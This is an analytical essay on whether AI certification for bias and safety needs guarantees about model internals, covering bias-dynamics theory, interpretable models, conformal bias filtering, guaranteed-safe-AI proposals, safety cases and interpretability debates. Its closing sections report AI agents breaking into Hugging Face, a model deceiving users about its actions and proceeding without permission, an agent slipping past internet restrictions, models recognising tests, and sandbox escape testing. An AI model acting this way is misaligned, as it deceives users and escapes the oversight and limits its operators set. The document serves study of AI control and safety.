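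Bilinear layers are harder to analyse when stacked, because two in a row produce products of four inputs, and twelve can produce products of 4,096. A transformer also has attention and normalisation, which aren't bilinear. For deeper models, the researchers used sparse autoencoders to choose which outputs to analyse, so their results depended on data again. Two patterns were usually enough to approximate a feature with a correlation above 0.75 when it was active, but a high correlation doesn't limit the error on any particular input. The researchers think it is plausible to prove bounds on a layer's output from the weights that a circuit leaves out, but they haven't done it.

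### Predicting which group training will favour

A theory of training could warn a developer about bias before the network exists. Jain, Nobahari and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Motion*, solve a simple case exactly. They make these assumptions:

- There are two groups, and the people in each form a bell-shaped cluster described by d numbers.
- Each group has its own linear rule for the correct yes-or-no answer.
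- The model is linear and learns from one new example at a time by gradient descent on the squared error.
- d grows without limit.

Here bias means the model has a larger error for one group than for the other. Random variation in training provably becomes negligible as d grows, so a few formulas describe the whole process. Simulations with d = 1,000 matched the formulas closely.

In the formulas, η is the learning rate, v is how far apart the groups are and Δ is the average variance within them. The model learns to use the difference between the groups over a time of about 1/(η(v + Δ)), and the correct rule over a time of about 1/(ηΔ). In one example, η = 0.5, v = 16 and Δ = 0.1, so the times are about 0.12 and 20. Most people in one group have the answer "yes" and most in the other have "no", so judging people by their group alone is right 90% of the time. The model learns this shortcut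 about 160 times faster than the correct rule, and later unlearns it.

In general, the theory predicts that the favoured group can change twice:

1. At first, the model favours the group that is larger and has more one-sided answers.
2. It then favours the group with more variance.
3. With a small learning rate, it ends up favouring the group with the larger value of (share of the data) × √variance.

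Suppose one group makes up 80% of the data and has a variance of 0.1, while the other has a variance of 1. Suppose also that the clusters have the same centre, which removes the first phase. If the groups' rules are similar, the minority's error initially falls about three times as fast as the majority's, since √(1/0.1) ≈ 3.2. But the model ends up favouring the majority, because 0.8·√0.1 ≈ 0.25 is larger than 0.2·√1 = 0.20.

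Real networks partly followed these predictions. Jain and colleagues trained small two-layer networks to detect rotated handwritten digits, with the digits 0 to 4 as one group and 5 to 9 as the other. By changing the groups' sizes, brightness and balance of answers, they made the favoured group change once or twice, as predicted. On photographs of objects, the network favoured the brighter group first, and the groups' sizes made little difference until late in training.

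The evidence from photographs of celebrities is weaker. The researchers trained only the last layer of an existing network and found that the favoured group changed for three combinations of attributes but not for several others. The final prediction is also sensitive to ordinary training choices. On artificial data, a penalty on large weights made a two-layer network end up favouring the group with more variance instead of the group with less.

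Such a theory is far from a guarantee about one deployed model. Its exact results describe a linear model on idealised data, and for real networks it predicts at most the order of events, with no bound on the error. It also doesn't use the finished weights. A certifier who has the model can measure its error rates for the two groups directly. The theory is more useful for deciding when to measure them, because a model that treats two groups equally at one point in training may favour either one later.

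### Readable models from the start

In a 2019 article, *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that developers should avoid opaque models for high-stakes decisions. She points out that an explanation of an opaque model can't be completely faithful, because it would then be equivalent to the model and could replace it. She also rejects the assumption that interpretable models must be less accurate, at least for data whose features already have a clear meaning.

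Her best-known example concerns COMPAS, the commercial risk score. A short list of rules predicted rearrest in Broward County about as accurately. It predicts a new arrest for:

- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences
- anyone with more than three previous offences

Anyone can prove properties of this model by reading its rules. A man and a woman with the same age and record get different predictions if and only if they are 18 to 20 and have at most three previous offences. A certifier might well reject the rules because of this difference, but wouldn't need a verifier or circuit analysis to find it. Chouldechova's result about groups with different base rates still applies to these rules.

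The example doesn't prove that readable models can match neural networks, because COMPAS is not known to be a neural network and its predictions are only moderately accurate. Other evidence supports Rudin's view when the data are tables of meaningful features. For example, the best of the certified fair trees by Jovanović and colleagues lost very little accuracy. An employer who scores applicants from a form therefore has little reason to start with an opaque network, and should have to show that the network is more accurate.

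For images and free text, the features have no clear meaning until a network has computed them, and making a model readable has much greater drawbacks. Pearce and colleagues note that forcing a network to use concepts chosen by people usually requires labelled examples and lowers accuracy. The weight-sparse transformers learn their own concepts, but they need at least 100 times the computation of ordinary transformers. An employer can avoid the problem by having people turn each application into a form that a readable model can score. Nobody has built a readable model that could replace a general-purpose chatbot, so applying Rudin's rule there would mean not using such chatbots for high-stakes decisions.

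## Whether certification has to wait for guarantees about internals

The claim that certification has to wait for guarantees about internals rests on four premises:

1. To certify a system is to vouch for how it will behave in conditions that nobody has tested.
2. Behavioural tests cannot support such a promise about bias or safety.
3. Only guarantees derived from the system's internals can support it.
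4. To correct a bias reliably, we have to know the mechanism that produces it.

If all four premises are true, a certifier can't approve a system, or a repair to it, until someone has produced such a guarantee. Researchers differ on which premises they accept, and one can accept several without accepting the conclusion. Barez and colleagues, for example, largely accept the second premise for safety but would let developers deploy most systems without a full account of their mechanisms.

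### Certificates for a limited use

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* uses the first premise to argue against relying on tests alone. Barez and colleagues also have it in mind when they list guarantees that must hold beyond the tested inputs as one of the main reasons to study mechanisms.

Medicines seem to show that certification need not wait for guarantees about internals. Doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades, although researchers still disagree about how it works. Regulators approve drugs mainly because trials show that the benefits outweigh the harms, and they approve them for a particular illness, dose and group of patients. A certificate for an AI system could be just as narrow. Safety-critical industries have long used documents called safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured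 and defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

But even a narrow approval covers patients who weren't in the trial, so the regulator is still vouching for the drug in untested conditions. With medicines, this is sometimes possible without knowing the mechanism, because new patients' bodies work much like those of the patients in the trial, the molecule stays the same after approval, and a drug can't detect that it is being tested. An AI system that scores one kind of application form with fixed weights comes fairly close to meeting these conditions. A chatbot does not if it is updated frequently, answers questions on any subject and can often detect when it is being tested.

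Trials also miss rare side effects, so regulators keep collecting reports after approval and sometimes withdraw a drug. A certifier of AI could likewise collect reports of failures after certification and withdraw a certificate.

### Statistical guarantees and monitoring after release

Seth and Sankarapu accept the second premise for hidden objectives but not for bias. Demir and colleagues come close to accepting it for bias, at least for forced-choice tests. Barez and colleagues support the premise more generally, arguing that a behavioural test can confirm that a model has a capability but not that it lacks one.

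OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a recent case in which monitoring a limited release caught failures that tests before deployment had missed. The failures occurred while some OpenAI staff were using a model trained for long tasks. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. So one objection to the second premise is that a certifier could accept a statistical guarantee and rely on monitoring to catch the failures it doesn't cover.

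Conformal prediction is a popular way to get such a guarantee. It turns a model's scores into a set of answers that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability. Suppose we score 99 examples with known answers by how badly the model did on each, and take the 90th lowest score as a limit. If a new example is exchangeable with these 99, meaning that every order of the 100 examples is equally likely, its score is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of falling within the limit. This argument doesn't depend on how the model works.

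Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026), in *COFT*, apply the idea to social bias in language models. A language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability and then picking one. COFT runs the model twice at each step, once on the original prompt and once on a copy in which a neutral mask replaces any words that reveal a sensitive attribute. It then takes three steps:

1. It blends the two sets of probabilities, in proportion to (original)¹⁻λ · (masked)λ, where λ is between 0 and 1.
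2. It keeps only the tokens whose probability is at least τ both in the blend and with the masked prompt.
3. It draws the next token from those that remain, using the blended probabilities.

Suppose a prompt about a woman makes "nurse" four times as likely as "doctor", and the two are equally likely when the prompt is masked. With λ = 0.6, close to the value Fayyazi and colleagues chose in one tuning experiment, the blended odds are 4⁰·⁴, or about 1.7 to 1. If these were the only two options, the probability of "nurse" would fall from 80% to 64%.

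The conformal part is the choice of τ, which Fayyazi and colleagues set on sample texts so that the true next token passes the filter with probability at least 1 − α. They chose α = 10%.

The method reduced bias on all six datasets tested. For the language model LLaMA-2-13B, the gap in selection rates on a hiring dataset fell from 18.4 to 11.8 percentage points, and the rate of biased answers on a set of questions fell from 27% to 14%. Accuracy on maths problems barely changed, going from 47.9% to 47.5%, and the model produced text about 10% more slowly.

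The guarantee concerns whether the true next token passes the filter, not whether the output is biased. A filter that let every token through would also satisfy it, so a system can meet the certificate and still show a gap of 11.8 points in hiring. Blending, which has no such guarantee, reduced bias more than the filter did. The average bias score across the six datasets was 0.149 with blending alone, 0.171 with the filter alone and 0.129 with both.

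Fayyazi and colleagues say that the guarantee applies to single steps. The theorem allows the true token to fail the filter about 26 times on average in an answer of 256 tokens, their maximum length. We could be 90% sure that it never fails by dividing the remaining 10% among the steps, which gives α of about 0.04% per step. Calibrating a limit that strict takes at least 2,559 examples.

Exchangeability is the most fragile assumption. In Karvonen and Marks's experiments, adding a real company's details to a prompt could greatly increase racial bias, so prompts from a new employer may not be exchangeable with the ones used for calibration. COFT includes a correction for such changes, but it requires reliable estimates of how much more or less common each kind of prompt has become. COFT also depends on someone masking the right words. If the mask covers a candidate's name but not a historically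 Black college, the masked prompt still reveals race. If no token passes the filter, COFT picks the most likely one in the blend, a choice the guarantee doesn't cover.

Monitoring can make up for much of this if the harm is common and reversible. If interview rates in both groups are near 50%, an 11-point gap is twice its standard error once the employer has records of about 165 applicants from each group. By then, about 18 people will have missed an interview because of the bias, but the employer can review their applications again. Monitoring requires the employer to know applicants' groups, and it can miss biases that average out.

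The same approach doesn't work for a failure that could kill many people, because even one case is too many. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) sketches how developers could still use tests to argue that a system is safe from such failures. Scheming means pursuing hidden goals while appearing to cooperate. One argument is that a system is safe, whatever its goals, if it isn't capable of scheming or of causing serious harm that way. Developers can test this by helping the system to succeed and seeing whether it still fails. The argument gets weaker as systems become more capable, and it assumes that the system isn't failing on purpose.

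The second premise is therefore too strong for bias that affects many people when a system's use is stable, but it is hard to refute for rare catastrophes caused by capable systems.

### Guarantees placed around the model

Supporters of what Barez and colleagues call ambitious interpretability accept the third premise in the case of safety. They want a complete understanding of how a model computes its outputs, because they think anything less can't rule out hidden failures.

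Some properties can be certified without guarantees about internals. For example, a program can use the two-neuron hiring network to score every applicant twice, once as a member of each group, and report the average. Both members of a matched pair get the same score, because the program computes the same average for both. At x = 1, each gets (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75. This proof works for any network and doesn't require reading the weights.

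COFT would give a similar guarantee with λ = 1. The output would then depend only on the masked prompt, so two prompts that become identical after masking would get the same probabilities for every answer. However, prompts that differ only in a name might not become identical, because COFT replaces a three-token name with three masks. A model could therefore still distinguish a long name from a short one.

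Dalrymple and colleagues generalise this approach in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They ask for a world model, a specification of which effects on the world are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification according to the world model. The AI system can remain a black box if something simpler checks its actions.

Suppose an AI system controls how much water flows into a reservoir, which overflows above 10 metres. In the world model, the level changes once an hour, and rain adds at most 0.1 metres each time. The specification is that the level never exceeds 10 metres. If the AI asks for an inflow that would add u metres, a small checking program allows it only if

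level + u + 0.1 ≤ 10

Otherwise, the program shuts off the inflow and opens a drain that removes 0.2 metres an hour. The level then falls by at least 0.1 metres, even in the heaviest rain. In both cases, a water level that starts the hour at or below 10 metres ends it at or below 10 metres, so the reservoir never overflows, whatever the AI does.

The proof fails if the world model is wrong. If a storm adds 0.3 metres an hour, the reservoir can overflow with the drain open. In a 2024 essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argues more generally that proofs apply to mathematical models and not to the world itself, and that we are unlikely to have accurate enough models of things as complicated as the human body any time soon. A world model doesn't have to be complete. The one for the reservoir only sets an upper limit on the rain and doesn't predict it. But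 it is hard to think of a similar limit on what people might do with a chatbot's advice.

Two efforts have grown out of this proposal. Dalrymple joined the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency to run Safeguarded AI, a programme that funds tools for writing world models and specifications and for checking proofs about them. Yoshua Bengio, who co-wrote the proposal, founded the non-profit LawZero to build an AI system that estimates how likely another system's actions are to cause harm. Such estimates could be used to block many dangerous actions, but they would not be proofs.

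As of 2026, proofs of this kind exist for small control problems, such as those in that year's verification competition, but nobody has published a comparable proof for a general-purpose chatbot.

Other arguments for safety rely on how developers train a system instead of on its internals. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) concerns a system that learns to be honest by debating, with further training during use to keep it honest. The argument depends on four claims:

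- The system has become good at the debate game.
- A system that is good at the game is mostly honest.
- The system won't become significantly less honest during deployment.
- The situation in which people use it can tolerate some errors.

None of these claims describes a mechanism, so the sketch shows what a safety argument could look like without one. But all four have to hold, and if we are 95% sure of each, we can be only about 80% sure of the whole argument. The claim that honesty will last also concerns conditions that nobody has tested, so someone who accepts the second premise will ask what supports that claim. The sketch itself lists open problems that researchers would have to solve before the argument could be compelling.

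These alternatives all need either a property simple enough to check from outside the network or an assumption about what training does. Deception currently meets neither condition, because there is no formula for a deceptive answer and nobody can yet prove that a training method prevents one. The third premise is therefore most plausible for the properties that are also hardest to prove from the weights.

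### Equal error rates without knowing the mechanism

The essay *The endgame for mechanistic interpretability* comes closest to the fourth premise, since it argues that researchers should trace each failure to a mechanism before they repair it. Barez and colleagues make the weaker claim that removing one capability without damaging others may require locating the parts of the model responsible for it.

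Hardt, Price and Srebro showed in 2016 that an employer can equalise error rates knowing only applicants' scores, their groups and how well similar people turned out to do the job. The method is to use a different cutoff for each group. Suppose that each group has 100 applicants who would do the job well and 100 who wouldn't:

| | Group 0, cutoff 6 | Group 1, cutoff 6 | Group 1, cutoff 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
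| Good applicants hired | 80 | 60 | 80 |
| Unsuitable applicants hired | 20 | 15 | 30 |

If the cutoff is 6 for everyone, good applicants in group 1 are less likely to get the job. Lowering group 1's cutoff to 5 removes this difference, and nobody has to know why the group's scores were lower.

Equalized odds also requires unsuitable applicants to have the same chance in both groups, and here the rates are now 20% and 30%. The employer can fix this with chance. For one in six applicants from group 0, it ignores the score and hires with a probability of 80%. The rates in group 0 become

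- good applicants: 5/6 · 80% + 1/6 · 80% = 80%
- unsuitable applicants: 5/6 · 20% + 1/6 · 80% = 30%

Both groups now have the same error rates, but only because the employer makes worse decisions about group 0. The scores contain less information about group 1, and changing the cutoffs can't add any.

Adjusting cutoffs also doesn't correct the treatment of individuals. In the two-neuron hiring network, suppose x is uniform in both groups and the employer hires everyone who scores at least 0.7. The employer then hires 30% of group 0 but only 29.6% of group 1, because the penalty pushes the scores of group 1's best applicants below 0.7. Lowering the cutoff for group 1 to 0.696 raises its rate to exactly 30%, so an audit of hiring rates would find nothing wrong. But the employer still rejects everyone in group 1 with x above 0.996 and fills their places with applicants who score just below 0.7.

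The program that averages two scores would treat matched pairs equally, but it would also lower the score of the best applicants in group 0 from 1 to 0.75. Only someone who knows about h2 can delete it and restore the right scores for everyone.

The cutoffs suit only the population whose records the employer used, and they are only as fair as those records. To apply them, the employer has to know each applicant's group, and US law forbids using different cutoffs by race or sex on employment tests. The method also can't be used on a chatbot's written answers, because they have no cutoff to adjust.

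Still, the fourth premise is too strong. Cutoffs are enough to equalize error rates in a stable population. Karvonen and Marks also removed most of the bias in interview decisions by shifting activations along a few directions. They needed access to the models' internals but didn't have to know how the models turned a name into a decision.

Knowing the mechanism doesn't guarantee a repair either. Barez and colleagues point out that researchers can identify and confirm a mechanism without being able to control the behaviour reliably, partly because other components may take over when they disable one. An edit that works on one set of inputs often works less well on related ones. Deleting h2 is enough in the hiring network because no other component can take over its role. A certifier of a large model would have to check the model again after the repair.

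### Complete understanding or one check among several

Even if the premises were true, it would matter whether anyone could produce the guarantees. In the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio (2024) and 75 experts called the techniques for explaining a general-purpose model's outputs "severely limited". Researchers disagree about how much these techniques can improve.

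Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on weight-sparse transformers, set out the ambitious view in 2025. According to Barez and colleagues, he proposes pursuing measurable goals that start easy and become stricter. One is that people can predict from a feature's description when it will be active. Another is that a circuit be both necessary and sufficient for the behaviour it explains. He acknowledges that present tools fall far short of complete understanding.

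Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, set a nearer target in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He wants interpretability to be able to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. That target is ambitious, but meeting it would still give no guarantee about the problems that go undetected.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, argued the same year that interpretability won't reliably find deceptive AI and should be one layer of defence among several. His team has since adopted what they call a pragmatic approach. They choose tasks that they can measure on today's models and that resemble problems they expect in future ones, then use whatever method works best, including methods that don't use the model's internals.

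In one such task, Anthropic researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. The fourth, which had no access to the weights or the training data, failed. The result supports giving auditors more access, but it doesn't show that they need a complete understanding of the model, since none of the successful teams had one.

Other evidence is less favourable to methods that use internals. Barez and colleagues report that automated auditors gained no clear advantage from current tools that translate activations into words, and that instructing a model in its prompt often controls its behaviour better than changing its activations does.

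Supporters of the ambitious approach can reply that partial understanding produces false confidence. Barez and colleagues describe researchers who examine 30% of a model's computation and find no circuit for deception, although there could be one in the other 70%. They recommend reporting exactly what was searched, for example that no such circuit was found among the tenth of connections with the strongest influence. Such a report would be useful to a certifier, but it wouldn't establish that the model isn't deceptive.

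The disagreement depends largely on whether different checks fail for different reasons. Suppose each of three checks misses 10% of dangerous models. If the checks fail independently, only 0.1% of dangerous models get past all three, but if they all miss the same models, 10% do. A model that recognises tests might behave well in every behavioural test, but a check of its activations is more likely to fail for a different reason, so even an imperfect one is valuable. However, Barez and colleagues warn that capable models may learn to represent information in ways that are hard to analyse, especially if developers deploy or publish the analysis methods.

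They conclude that mechanistic interpretability can't guarantee safety by itself and should be one of several layers of protection. They also say the idea that understanding a model makes it safer is largely untested. They argue that waiting for full understanding would delay useful products and the experience gained from using them, so developers should generally be allowed to deploy systems that meet well-defined practical thresholds. They make an exception for high-stakes domains but don't say what it would require. Hiring and catastrophic risk both seem high-stakes, so the exception leaves both cases undecided.

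### What developers offer in 2026

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. The proposal's first guidelines cover technical safeguards, working practices and the investigation of incidents of model misbehavior. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

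In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator thezvi thinks full implementation would greatly improve on current practice but doesn't know whether it would be enough. He also reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a body for safety standards by early 2027.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) announced that the company had introduced safety cases and now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. It says that OpenAI "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm" during research, so it relies heavily on restricting what models can reach. After its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, OpenAI decided not to depend on these restrictions alone, and it now monitors its frontier models in most settings.

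eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the monitoring includes classifiers that run on a model's activations. Anthropic's system cards also contain evidence from internals, such as the share of test transcripts in which a model's awareness of being tested appeared to influence its choices.

None of this evidence amounts to a guarantee:

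| Evidence | Type | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's rates of evaluation awareness | observation | how often a judge found internal signs of it in sampled transcripts |
| Anthropic's suppression of test awareness | observation | how behaviour changed on the inputs in the experiment |
| OpenAI's classifiers on activations | observation | whether a known warning sign is present on a particular input |
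| OpenAI's tests of GPT-6.1 Astra | observation | that the model misbehaves in some situations |
| OpenAI's attacks on its own sandbox | observation | whether these attackers could get out |
| A safety case | argument | a conclusion as reliable as the claims behind it |

Observed behavior can be enough to reject a system. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because tests showed that it deceived users about its actions more than its predecessor did and went ahead with tasks without permission. OpenAI didn't need to know what inside the model caused this behavior to reject it, but passing the tests would have been much weaker evidence for approving it.

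Among OpenAI's safeguards, a proof seems most feasible for the sandbox. "No message from the training cluster reaches the internet" is a precise statement about network equipment and software, which are much simpler than a large language model. OpenAI cuts the cluster off in several ways and has teams of its strongest models try to escape. But these attempts are still a behavioural test of the sandbox, and they could miss a gap. In September an agent found a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions and used it to query a public chatbot.
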